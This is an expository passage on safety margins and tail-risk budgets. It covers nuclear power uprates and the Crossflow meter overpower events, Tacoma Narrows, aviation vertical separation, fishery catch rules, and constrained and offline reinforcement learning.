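The safety case rested on the many other cautious assumptions in Appendix K rather than on the history. The NRC judged these assumptions much larger than the 2%. For example, operators had to add 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown, and to assume the most damaging single failure of the cooling equipment. Experiments since 1974 suggested that the cautious assumptions raised the predicted peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in power altered that temperature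 by only about 15°F (8°C), so giving up the whole 2% would reduce the margin by about 30°F.

The NRC also expected operators to use the margin that better meters freed up. NEI argued that a plant with a better meter was safer because it was less likely to exceed the power assumed in its analysis. The NRC replied that this was not necessarily true for a plant that then raised its power, because other effects of the increase might reduce the overall margin, though probably only slightly. It considered such reductions acceptable if they were "small and controlled". Operators who did not want more power could use the freed margin in other ways, such as relaxing the required flow from emergency pumps.

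The industry group NEI proposed letting a plant whose measurement error turned out to exceed 2% offset the excess against the other cautious assumptions in Appendix K. Although the NRC had just relied on those assumptions to justify a smaller power margin, it refused to let operators trade one against another in this "piecemeal" way. A plant with too large an error would have to correct it, for instance by reducing power, or redo its whole analysis with realistic methods that accounted for every uncertainty.

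### Byron and Braidwood

Caldon competed with Crossflow, an ultrasonic meter made by the Advanced Measurement and Analysis Group and sold by the reactor company Westinghouse. Exelon's Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, with two reactors each, began using Crossflow in the spring of 1999.

They used the ultrasonic meter to correct the venturi's readings, not to obtain an uprate. Deposits can build up in a venturi and distort its reading, which may leave a plant running below its licensed power without the operators knowing. The operators compared the two meters, worked out a correction factor and recovered the lost output. This practice, known as power recovery, left the licensed limit and the 2% margin unchanged and did not require NRC staff review. But if the ultrasonic meter reads too low, the corrected figure is also too low, and the reactor exceeds its limit while the control room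 display shows 100%.

The first clue was that Byron produced more power than Braidwood, although the reactors were identical. *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant* (Crane, 2004), a memo to employees from Exelon's chief nuclear officer, describes repeated evaluations in which company, vendor and independent experts tried to explain the difference. In August 2003 engineers at Byron 1 compared the flow in the main feedwater pipe with the total that meters showed in its four branches. The figures disagreed, and some of the meters' signals looked abnormal.

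In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003), the plants first estimated that they might have exceeded their licensed power by about 1.5% at Byron 1, 0.6% at Byron 2 and up to 0.8% at Braidwood 2. Braidwood 1 appeared unaffected. By April 2004, Crane had confirmed that all four reactors had run above their licensed power and that Byron 1 had reached 102.6%, but nobody yet knew the technical cause.

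Exelon reported that the reactors had not exceeded their safety analysis criteria. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, classed the overpower at Byron 1 as a "significant event", a label for events that could appreciably reduce a plant's safety or reliability. Exelon's managers also began reviewing how the episode should affect the staff incentive programmes.

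The worst reading was higher than the 102% that Appendix K had operators assume, so a 2% margin alone would not have covered it. The NRC had estimated that each extra 1% of power would add 15°F to the cladding temperature in an accident, so running 2.6% over the limit would add about 39°F (22°C). That is small compared with the hundreds of degrees of margin that the other assumptions provided. The NRC's argument from 2000 therefore held up well in this case, because those larger margins were still in place when the instrument failed.

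The meter's stated error did not hold up. NRC staff had approved the Crossflow design in March 2000 as capable of an uncertainty of 0.5% or less, depending on the installation, and the error at Byron 1 was about five times that. Suppose Byron 1 had also held a 1.5% uprate on the strength of the meter. The same misreading would have put it at 1.015 × 1.026 = 104.1% of its old limit, more than two percentage points above the power assumed in an Appendix K analysis. (A plant seeking an uprate had to follow installation procedures and an error analysis that NRC staff reviewed, so the fault might have come to light first.)

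### Fort Calhoun and the other users of the meter

At the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, tests caught a fault in time. In January 2004 the NRC approved a 1.6% increase in the plant's licensed power, from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt, based partly on the use of a Crossflow meter. An analysis at 102% of the old limit assumed 1,530 MWt, so the gap between licensed and analysed power was to shrink from 30 MWt to 6.

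The operator, Omaha Public Power District, had promised to finish installing and testing the meter before it raised the power. According to Wang's *Fort Calhoun Station, Unit No. 1* (2004), written for the NRC, testing showed a small discrepancy in the flow readings, which the operator could not resolve even with a 90-day extension. The NRC restored the old limit in May 2004, a day before the extension ran out. The reactor had never run at the higher power. The operator later planned a second request, for 1,522 MWt, with the same kind of meter, and NRC reviewers found it unacceptable in 2007.

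By then, 30 US reactors had Crossflow, according to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004). Seventeen used it to recover lost output and 13 used it for measurement uprates. NRC staff had examined the calculations for the uprates but had not specifically reviewed the installations at the other 17 reactors.

The regulator took years to act on the design as a whole. According to a chronology in the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, an internal staff note, NRC reactor specialists had concluded by January 2003 that Crossflow had caused overpower at Byron and Braidwood. That was seven months before the plants cut their power and a year before the NRC approved the uprate at Fort Calhoun. A task group identified problems with the meters in July 2004. The specialists then lost responsibility for the review for a year, and the technical position had not changed when they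 got it back. In September 2005 the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland reduced power after a Crossflow error. By mid-2007 the staff counted six plants that had run over their limits. They described the matter as "of limited safety concern but with significant economic and political implications".

The NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new and future uses in September 2007. It objected mainly that the makers had calibrated the meter in a laboratory and assumed the results would apply to a plant's pipework. It also criticised the treatment of acoustic noise and the lack of regular calibration inside the plant against a traceable standard. These were unmodelled errors, because the claimed uncertainty of 0.5% omitted some of their causes and underweighted others. The NRC did not make existing users stop, and it judged the safety significance low because the accident analyses contained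 other margins.

Caldon's meter passed the same re-evaluation in 2006, apart from a minor point about replacing its sensors. Better measurement was therefore possible, and a fixed 2% margin for every plant would have denied some of them extra output that their instruments justified. But the NRC had accepted both designs in 2000, and no one could tell from the claims on paper which one would fail. Byron and Braidwood eventually received measurement uprates of 1.6% in 2014.

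### Tacoma Narrows

Other margins remained at Byron, so nobody was hurt. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State left out the stiffness that had protected earlier bridges from an effect the engineers' theory omitted. The bridge fell in 1940, four months after it opened.

The roadway of a suspension bridge hangs from cables. Early calculations left out how the cables change shape under traffic, so they required a very stiff deck, usually with deep trusses along its sides. In 1888 the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published a better method, deflection theory. A heavy cable under tension resists being pulled out of shape, so on a long span the cables hold the roadway steady and the deck can be lighter. Leon Moisseiff, a leading American bridge designer, used the theory for the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. In 1933 he and Frederick Lienhard extended it to the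 sideways push of a steady wind.

The theory was sound for the loads it covered. At Tacoma, the state's engineer Clark Eldridge had proposed trusses 25 feet (7.6 metres) deep to stiffen a main span of 2,800 feet. Moisseiff replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, or 1/350 of the span, which made the bridge cheaper and more elegant. Theodore Condron, who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, recommended widening the deck from 39 feet to 52, but the design went ahead with the narrower deck.

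The deck rippled in light winds even during construction. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, it began to twist from side to side, and about an hour later the main span fell into the water. A steady wind of that strength should have been harmless, because the designers had allowed for much greater sideways pressure.

They had left out the effect of the deck's own movement on the air. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, which pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Each swing took more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb. Engineers call this flutter. Billah and Scanlan showed in 1991 that a steady wind is enough to cause it, so many textbooks are wrong to describe the collapse as simple resonance, in which gusts happen to match a structure's natural rhythm.

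In earlier bridges, deep trusses also stiffened the deck against twisting and let the wind pass through, but the calculations did not include these effects. Deflection theory showed that a long bridge needed less stiffness for traffic, and the designers removed the excess without asking whether it served another purpose. The bridge that replaced Tacoma Narrows in 1950 had a wider deck and open trusses 33 feet deep, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel.

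The NRC's search of its archives was a sensible precaution against this kind of mistake, but a search can only recover reasons that someone wrote down. No designer had specified deep trusses to prevent flutter, so Moisseiff could not have found that reason in any record. The early rippling of the deck and the unexplained difference in output between Byron and Braidwood were better warnings.

### Small, counted increases in risk

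A regulator that justifies each cut by pointing to the margins that remain can justify the next cut the same way. The NRC's most systematic answer to this objection is Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998. It is for operators who support a proposed change with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways an accident could happen and adds up their probabilities.

The guide sets five conditions. A change must:

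- comply with the regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption;
- preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection;
- keep sufficient safety margins;
- increase risk only slightly, if at all;
- come with a plan to monitor its effects.

For the fourth condition, the NRC uses the yearly chance that a reactor's core will be damaged:

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
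|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without needing a figure for the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times as strict.

Small increases can still add up. A plant with a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000 would reach 1 in 10,000 after 50 changes that each added 1 in a million. The guide therefore has the NRC consider the combined effect of earlier changes and the latest one. This is a stronger safeguard than a general assurance that plenty of margin remains, because the operator has to estimate each increase and the regulator can add up the estimates. Aviation regulators use a similar calculation when they let aircraft fly closer together.

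However, the count includes only the risks in the model. An engineer using such a model for the Tacoma design in 1938 would have left out flutter, so the slimmer deck would have seemed to add almost no risk. The guide asks operators to consider how incomplete their models may be, and it requires defence in depth and safety margins in addition to a low calculated risk. But it sets no number for a "sufficient" margin, so reviewers have to judge that part of the test themselves.

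A measurement uprate does not have to go through this test either, because the guide is voluntary. Under the NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002), reviewers first check whether a plant's existing safety analyses already cover the new power level. If so, the staff do not carry out a detailed review. An analysis at 102% of the old limit will often cover a measurement uprate, provided the meter is as accurate as claimed. In 2002 the whole process typically took six to eight months.

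### Uprates in 2025 and 2026

Measurement uprates have become routine. The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*, as updated in May 2025, lists 172 uprates since 1977. Of these, 73 are measurement uprates of between 0.4% and 1.7%, including the last ten on the list, which the agency approved between November 2017 and November 2021. Together the 73 allow about 3,450 MWt of extra heat, or roughly 1,150 megawatts of electricity, which is about the output of one large reactor. This gives some idea of how much output the fixed 2% margin had prevented. The other uprates, which range up to 20%, supplied about 86% of the added power and often required new equipment.

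The total was still 172 in 2026, but operators are preparing many more requests. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, updated in March 2026, lists 32 applications due by 2032, totaling about 2,400 megawatts of electricity. Ten are measurement uprates, and 20 are "extended" uprates, the largest kind.

Technology companies and the federal government are paying for much of this expansion. In October 2026 Google agreed to a 20-year contract that will support 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 reactors owned by Constellation, which now runs Byron and Braidwood. The first uprate is due by 2028 (World Nuclear News, *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations*, 2026). In the same month the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for uprates and other work (Patel, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*, 2026). It also offered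 another operator, Vistra, up to $4.2 billion (Patel, *Vistra in Line for $4.2B DOE Loan Package to Uprate Nuclear Plants*, 2026).

Much of the new output will come from better equipment and does not depend on a smaller measurement margin. Constellation, for example, plans to gain about 135 megawatts from more efficient turbines at Byron and Braidwood by 2029.

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to shorten its reviews, and the agency is trying to review uprates faster. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* describes meetings in December 2025 at which the industry and NRC staff discussed how to do this. According to the NRC's *TH21 Powering Up*, a notice for a 2026 conference session, the agency now matches the depth of a review to the type of request, sets target times well below past averages, and is piloting AI tools to help reviewers. It is hard to judge whether faster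 reviews would miss more problems like Crossflow's, because the slower review in 2000 also missed those. Operators found the faults at Byron and Fort Calhoun by comparing meters with one another in working plants, and a shorter review need not remove those checks.

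## Does holding the accepted chance of disaster constant stop bolder action?

Instead of a fixed margin, many safety rules set a tail-risk budget, which is the largest chance of disaster that people may accept. People may act as boldly as they like within that budget. Even if the budget is the same for every action, people can become bolder when their forecasts improve, but the budget limits how much.

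### Chance constraints, value at risk and CVaR

Mathematicians call such a rule a chance constraint. For the crane described earlier, it is

P(load > breaking load) ≤ ε,

where P means probability and ε (epsilon) is the budget. If the breaking load is normally distributed around an estimate m with a standard deviation s, this is the same as

load ≤ m − z × s,

where z depends only on ε. With the owner's budget of 0.1%, z is again 3.09. The chance constraint is therefore the scaled margin under another name, and the whole gain from a better forecast goes into heavier lifts.

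Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same limit as an amount of loss. For a loss L and a confidence level α, such as 99%, VaR is the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) is at least α. A firm with a yearly 99% VaR of £1 million should lose more than £1 million in at most one year in 100. Capping the 99% VaR at £1 million is therefore a chance constraint with a budget of 1%.

VaR ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose two ferries each have a 0.5% chance of sinking in a given year with the loss of everyone aboard, and one carries 100 people while the other carries 1,000. The 99% VaR is zero deaths for both, because in 99% of years neither sinks. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which bank regulators call expected shortfall and use in their trading rules, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

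CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

Each ferry sinks in half of its worst 1% of years, so the 99% CVaR is 50 deaths for the small ferry and 500 for the large one.

When a disaster has a fixed size D and a probability p smaller than 1 − α, its CVaR is p × D/(1 − α). A shipping company already at its CVaR cap must therefore halve the chance of sinking to carry twice as many people, whereas a chance constraint would let it carry them at the same chance of sinking. But if better weather forecasts halve that chance, the CVaR cap lets the company double the number of passengers, which leaves expected deaths unchanged.

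A CVaR limit also allows the crane to lift heavier loads as the stated error shrinks. Suppose the owner requires that, in the worst 0.1% of cases, the load is on average no greater than the breaking load. If the errors are normally distributed, this takes a margin of 3.37 standard deviations instead of 3.09. The margin is 16.84 tonnes when the stated error is 5 tonnes, and it halves when the stated error halves.

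To keep some of the gain as safety, the owner has to reduce the budget as forecasts improve. A modest reduction has little effect on the real risk. If the owner halves the budget to 0.05% when the stated error halves, z rises only from 3.09 to 3.29, and the margin is 8.23 tonnes instead of 7.73. With the unmodelled error of 4 tonnes from the earlier example, the real risk is then 4.1% instead of 5.1%, a fall of only a fifth, although the stated risk has halved. Keeping the whole old margin would take a budget of about 3 in 10 billion, which few people would think to choose.

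### Aircraft that fly closer together

Aviation regulators have used a constant risk budget to decide how close together aircraft may fly. Pressure altimeters become less accurate as the air thins, so controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the gap they used lower down. As altimeters and autopilots improved, regulators cut the gap to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, starting over the North Atlantic in 1997. The change added six cruising levels to the existing seven.

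Analysts judge whether the smaller gap is safe by comparing the estimated collision risk with a "target level of safety", a maximum number of fatal accidents per flight hour. The estimate depends on how often aircraft pass one another at neighbouring levels, how likely two such aircraft are to be at the same height by mistake, and how likely they are to overlap sideways. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, has one target for technical risk, which comes from normal errors in measuring and holding height, and another for the risk from all causes together.

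The two targets gave opposite answers in Africa. Moek and Smeltink (2005), in *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, estimated what would happen if 53 states in the region adopted the 1,000-foot gap:

| Risk of vertical collision | Fatal accidents per billion flight hours | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| All causes, conventional model | 65.2 | 5 |
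| All causes, alternative model | 342.6 | 5 |

The altimeters were good enough, with technical risk at little more than half its target and, on the conventional model, only about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest came from operational incidents, such as aircraft climbing through another aircraft's level or levelling off at the wrong one. If regulators had looked only at the error that better instruments had reduced, they would have approved a change with a total risk thirteen times the overall target.

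The totals are uncertain. In the alternative model, three incidents in which an aircraft levelled off in the path of oncoming traffic accounted for more than three-quarters of the risk. The records covered about 240,000 flight hours, which is very little for judging a target of one accident in 200 million hours. Moek and Smeltink left out the benefit of on-board collision warnings, which would lower the estimates, but they thought crews and controllers had probably failed to report many incidents. They called for better reporting and substantial measures to reduce the number of incidents. The region adopted the smaller gap in September 2008, two years later than planned.

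Better navigation can also raise the risk of collision. Satellite navigation keeps aircraft close to the centre line of a route, so two aircraft at the same height by mistake are more likely to hit each other than if each had drifted a little to one side. Some pilots now fly slightly to the right of the centre line to restore part of the separation that drift used to provide.

European researchers are now studying whether to halve the gap again, to 500 feet. Aircraft would measure their height by satellite, which is more accurate than using air pressure and stays accurate at higher altitudes. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025) calculated that technical collision risk could in theory meet the target "by a small margin". The change would double the capacity of the airspace and save fuel by letting aircraft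 fly nearer their most efficient heights. Almost all the improvement in measurement would go into these benefits rather than added safety. The paper also lists problems to solve first, including the jamming and faking of satellite signals and the effect on collision-warning systems.

The collision target does not cover wakes, the pairs of spinning columns of air that aircraft leave behind them. Wakes sink and can roll another aircraft that flies into them. In *Analysis of the wake vortex encounter risk under reduced vertical separation*, Bauer and Koloschin simulated two days of European traffic, one calm and one windy, each with more than 20,000 flights. Potentially hazardous wake encounters were three to four times as common with a vertical gap of 500 feet as with 1,000 feet, and their average strength was about the same.

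Most of the additional encounters happened 500 feet below the aircraft that made the wake and 5 to 20 nautical miles behind it. Wakes usually sink less than 1,000 feet, so today's gap keeps most aircraft clear of them, even though it was set mainly to allow for altimeter error. The deep trusses of early suspension bridges gave a similar unplanned protection against flutter. The proposal would narrow the gap because altimeters are now more accurate, which would also remove the protection from wakes.

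A limit on the risk from one hazard cannot restrain bolder action that increases the risk from another. There is no official target for wake risk, so Bauer and Koloschin could not formally call the 500-foot gap unsafe. They thought it would probably be unacceptable without changes, such as using it only in suitable conditions or giving crews a tool that predicts wakes.

### A 40% chance of overfishing

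Fisheries managers on the US Pacific coast use a chance constraint with a much larger budget. Each fish stock has an overfishing limit, the catch that results from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield in the long run. Scientists can only estimate this limit, from surveys and catch records, in what they call a stock assessment. The managers then choose P* ("P-star"), the accepted chance that the permitted catch will exceed the true limit, and calculate

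catch = limit × exp(σ × Φ⁻¹(P*)).

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the limit, which is roughly the proportional error in the limit. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Φ⁻¹(P*) is zero when P* is 0.50, so there is no cut, and −0.253 when P* is 0.40.

The size of the cut depends heavily on how σ is estimated. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) collected repeated assessments of 17 well-studied Pacific stocks. The stated error in current stock size was 18% on average, but successive assessments of the same stock differed by 37%, which corresponds to a σ of 0.36. Estimates of the 1985 spawning population of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes across fifteen assessments.

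With a P* of 0.40, the 37% error gives a cut of 9%. The stated error of 18% would have given a cut of 4.4%, and the true chance of exceeding the limit would have been about 45% instead of 40%. The difference is small because σ has little effect when the budget is close to one-half. An accurate estimate of error matters more when the budget is stricter. With a budget of 0.1%, understating the error by half would raise the true chance to about 6%, some sixty times the budget.

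Stated errors were also a poor guide to which stocks needed the most caution. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had one of the two smallest stated errors, 9%, but the largest disagreement between assessments. When data are scarce, scientists often assume values for quantities such as the natural death rate instead of estimating them, and the stated error then leaves out the uncertainty in those quantities. Ralston and colleagues note that assessments of poorly known stocks can therefore look more certain than assessments of well-known ones. A rule based on stated error would then allow bolder fishing of the stocks scientists know less about.

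The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which sets catch limits off California, Oregon and Washington, therefore lets its scientists set σ above the default for each class of stock, but not below it. The default for the best-assessed stocks was 0.36 until 2019. The Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommended raising it to 0.50, with 1.0 for stocks with less data and 2.0 for those with very little.

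They also recommended that σ grow by 7.5% of its starting value for each year that an assessment ages, except for the stocks with the least data. With P* at 0.45, the cut for a well-assessed stock then rises from 6.1% in the first year to 10.0% in the tenth. Fishing therefore becomes more cautious automatically as knowledge goes out of date, until a new assessment returns σ to its starting value.

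The Council adopted both changes, and they were still in use in 2026. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) describes the default values of σ as lower limits and 0.45 as the highest P* allowed. For sablefish in 2027, it gives an overfishing limit of 14,935 tonnes and a permitted catch of 13,964 tonnes, which is 6.5% lower. The formula gives the same reduction when P* is 0.45 and σ is 0.5375, the minimum of 0.50 plus one year's growth.

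The floor may soon come down for some stocks. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Draft Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process* (2026), dated September, would divide the best-assessed stocks into three grades with a σ of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The lowest value is for stocks with excellent data, a model that fits them well and signs of favourable conditions in the sea. The formula gives these cuts for the values of σ discussed so far:

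| σ | Source | Cut if P* = 0.45 | Cut if P* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Average stated error | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | Draft value for the very best assessments | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.36 | Disagreement between assessments, and the minimum until 2019 | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | Minimum since 2019 | 6.1% | 11.9% |

There is a case for grades, because under a single σ an excellent assessment gets the same value as a mediocre one and fishing communities gain nothing from better data. The draft would also raise σ for the weakest of the three grades. But 0.25 is well below 0.36, which Ralston and colleagues called a lower bound because it left out errors in forecasting, in the best fishing rate and in the effects of climate.

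Fishing interests have pressed for larger catches in other ways. In a report to the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025), federal and Council staff noted that several catch limits had fallen since 2021, partly because of new assessments and partly because σ now grows as an assessment ages. One option they described was to raise the highest P* from 0.45 to 0.499. This would shrink the cut for a newly assessed stock from 6.1% to about 0.1% and allow about 950 more tonnes of sablefish to be caught in 2027. The staff said the scientific advisers would first have to confirm that σ did not need to change in response.

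The disputes also concern σ itself. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), the panel opposed new catch projections for two stocks because they used a revised formula that makes σ grow faster for fish with higher natural death rates. The panel objected that the Council's written procedures did not clearly set out the formula, and said stakeholders' faith in stock assessments was at an all-time low.

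For many stocks, the rule does not limit how much fishers catch. Since 2017, they have caught less than a quarter of the annual limit for about 40% of the stocks and stock groups that the Council manages. A higher P* would change little for these stocks, just as safety work changes little for a developer who would gain nothing by acting more boldly.

The real chance of setting the catch too high may exceed the nominal P*, even if nobody changes P* or σ. Managers tend to question an assessment that would force them to cut catches and accept one that would not. *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science* (Satterthwaite 2023) simulated managers who order a second assessment only for the stocks with the most pessimistic errors. Each assessment was unbiased, but the resulting catch limits were too high on average. If most of the error came from choices made in a particular assessment,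 repeating only 10% of the assessments introduced more bias than the cut for a P* of 0.45 could offset. Nobody has measured how often managers repeat assessments selectively in practice, and the simulated managers were better than real ones at spotting the mistaken assessments.

### A budget for each action or for the whole year

A small chance of disaster adds up when people take it often. If 1,000 independent actions each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster is

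1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 9.5%.

With 10,000 actions it is 63%. People can therefore become bolder by acting more often, without changing any single action. Better forecasts encourage this because they make each action more profitable. The aviation targets allow it too, since they apply to each flight hour. At the target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours, 100 million hours of flying a year would lead to one fatal accident every two years on average, and 200 million would lead to one every year.

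A risk budget for a whole period prevents this. Suppose the crane's owner accepts a 1% chance of a snapped cable in a year of 1,000 lifts. Each lift may then carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If the owner plans 2,000 lifts, the allowance for each must halve. The chance of at least one snapped cable can't exceed the sum of the chances for each lift, even when the lifts share a hidden cause of failure. Keeping that sum below 1% therefore keeps the year's risk below 1%, if the estimates for each lift are right. The owner may also divide the budget unequally and save most of it for the most important lifts.

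The risk budget must not reset after each success. If a manager draws up a new plan every month and limits the chance of disaster in that month to 1%, the chance of a disaster within a year can still reach 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. The manager needs to keep a running total of the risk already taken and subtract it from the budget, much as US nuclear regulators add up the small increases in risk they have approved for a plant.

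A yearly budget still lets each action become bolder. With a stated error of 5 tonnes, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per lift requires a margin of 21.3 tonnes. When the error halves, so does the margin, and the crane lifts 10.7 tonnes more each time at the same stated yearly risk. The yearly budget prevents more frequent lifts from adding risk, but the owner can still use the whole improvement in forecasting to lift heavier loads.

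### How many trials would prove that a rule works?

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a machine fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure in n independent trials would be (1 − 0.0001)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 30,000. So the regulator needs about 30,000 trials without failure to be 95% confident that the machine meets this limit. In general, n trials without failure give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. If one trial fails, the regulator needs about 47,000 trials in all for the same confidence.

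Shorter tests provide little evidence of safety. A machine that fails once in 1,000 uses, ten times the accepted rate, still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. Trials are also useful evidence only if they resemble future use. When the owner installs new software or starts lifting heavier loads, the old record no longer applies, so acting more boldly on a better forecast also weakens the evidence that the machine is safe.

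By the same arithmetic, showing that aviation meets its target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours would take 600 million hours without an accident. No region could collect that many hours before deciding whether to let aircraft fly closer together. Analysts instead count less serious events, such as aircraft flying at the wrong level, and calculate how often these would end in a collision. This method needs far fewer flight hours, but it depends on honest reporting and on a model of how incidents turn into accidents. The choice of model alone changed the African estimate fivefold.

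In fisheries, P* is hard to check for a different reason. Nobody ever observes the true overfishing limit. If scientists could observe it, a few dozen cases would be enough to test the rule, because an event with a 40% chance is common. Instead, they can only compare an old estimate with a newer one, and Satterthwaite points out that both may contain the same bias because similar people produced them in similar ways.

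### Agents that learn under a risk budget

In reinforcement learning, a computer agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Researchers can add a tail-risk budget by recording a cost whenever the agent does something dangerous, such as driving into a hazard, and capping the total cost of each run. A common method sets a price λ (lambda) on cost and trains the agent to maximise reward − λ × cost. After each batch of runs, the training program adjusts the price:

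new λ = λ + η × (average cost − d), but never less than zero.

Here d is the cap and η (eta) is a small constant. While the agent's average cost is above the cap, the price rises and the agent learns to be more careful. When its cost is below the cap, the price falls.

This method can produce risk compensation automatically. Suppose a better sensor helps the agent hit fewer hazards. Its hits fall below the cap, d, so the program lowers the penalty for each hit, and the agent learns to pass closer to hazards wherever that earns more reward. This continues until hits are back at the cap or further boldness earns no more reward. To keep the gain as safety, a designer has to lower d as the sensor improves or stop the penalty from falling.

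In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI tested agents of this kind on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, capping unsafe behavior at an average of 25 units per 1,000-step run. Agents trained with an adjustable penalty for unsafe behavior generally ended up close to the cap, and they earned less reward than agents trained without the penalty.

A cap on the average allows some very bad runs. If 95% of runs cost 10 units and 5% cost 310, the average is 25, but the 95% CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of runs, is 310. In 2017, Yinlam Chow and colleagues published algorithms that replace the cap on average cost with a cap on either the CVaR of the total cost or the chance that it exceeds a set amount. They tested the algorithms on a problem in which a buyer must decide each day whether to accept the current price or pay to wait. The risk-limited buyers paid somewhat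 more on average than buyers trained only to minimise average cost, but had fewer very expensive outcomes.

These caps apply to a whole run, so an agent cannot get round them by taking many small risks within one run, but it can by making more runs. They are also harder to learn to meet than a cap on the average. Only the worst 50 of 1,000 runs count towards a 95% CVaR, and a disaster with a chance of 1 in 10,000 will usually not appear in those 1,000 runs. A simulator can easily supply 30,000 runs, unlike a crane or an airline, but those runs contain only the hazards that its programmers thought to include.

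## How do pessimistic value estimates work in offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on records of past behaviour, such as hospital charts or logs of human driving. Researchers can use it when trials are dangerous and no good simulator exists. The agent tries nothing new during training, so it cannot discover that an action it favours is bad. Designers guard against such mistakes with pessimistic value estimates, which are lowered to account for uncertainty. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate.

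### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent must choose among 100 actions, all worth exactly 0, using data from one trial of each. Each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 results is about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest result expects about 2.5 from an action worth 0. Noise is as likely to raise a result as to lower it, but choosing the highest result favors actions whose noise was positive. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. More data weakens the effect, and with 25 trials of each action, the highest average would be about 0.5.

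Uneven records cause more trouble, because the least-tried actions have the noisiest averages. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for a true average of 0.25. If the record holds thousands of trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1. That action then has a recorded average of 1, so an agent that picks the highest average chooses it. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any record size of 500 trials or more, there is a problem in which this method loses almost 0.3 on average, even though about nine-tenths of the record concerns the best action.

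Errors also spread when a task has several steps. The estimated value of an early action includes the estimated value of what the agent does next, so a chance overestimate at the last step raises the estimates at all the steps that lead to it.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The standard remedy in theory comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their algorithm starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

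1. Estimate the worth of every action in every situation. This is the reward that the record predicts, plus the value already calculated for the situation that the action leads to.
2. Subtract a penalty b that is at least as large as the likely error in that estimate.
3. Keep the result within the possible range. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with three steps left the value must lie between 0 and 3.
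4. In each situation, choose the action with the highest penalised value.
5. Treat that value as the worth of the situation, and move to the step before.

Jin and colleagues compare the result with the best policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions that would earn the most if everything about the task were known. They prove that

shortfall ≤ 2 × (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_H),

where H is the number of steps and each b is the average penalty at that step along the path the best policy would take. If a task has two steps, with penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 along that path, the agent earns at most 0.6 less than the best possible. Penalties elsewhere do not enter the sum. The record may therefore say almost nothing about bad actions, as long as it covers the good ones.

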